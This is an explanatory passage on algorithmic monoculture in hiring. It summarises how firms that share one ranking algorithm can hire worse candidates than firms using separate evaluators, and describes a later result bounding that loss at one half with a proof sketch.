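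If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire often has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm can hire its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that candidate. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions, the first choice in one ranking is on average better than the second choice in another. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the human evaluators, the benefit of separate rankings can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Even then, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

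The loss was small in their examples. In one, with three candidates, the people hired were worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than human evaluators, everyone benefits from sharing it. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect of its own. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can gain from using the same ranking as its rival.

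Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) worked out how large the loss can be in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) They allowed any number of firms and sources of advice, and assumed that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. They proved that when no firm can gain by switching sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best choice of sources would achieve.

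The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones, in which each firm hires a certain candidate. Either earlier firms have already hired at least half of these candidates by value, or at least half of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes. In the first case, that half is already in the actual total. In the second, the firms could expect at least that much by switching sources, and since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

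The limit of one half applies only if no hire does more harm than good. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already found cases with harmful hires in which the best choice of sources produces a gain but the shared algorithm produces a loss. Neither paper includes a sudden failure of the shared algorithm, which would be a further disadvantage of relying on it.
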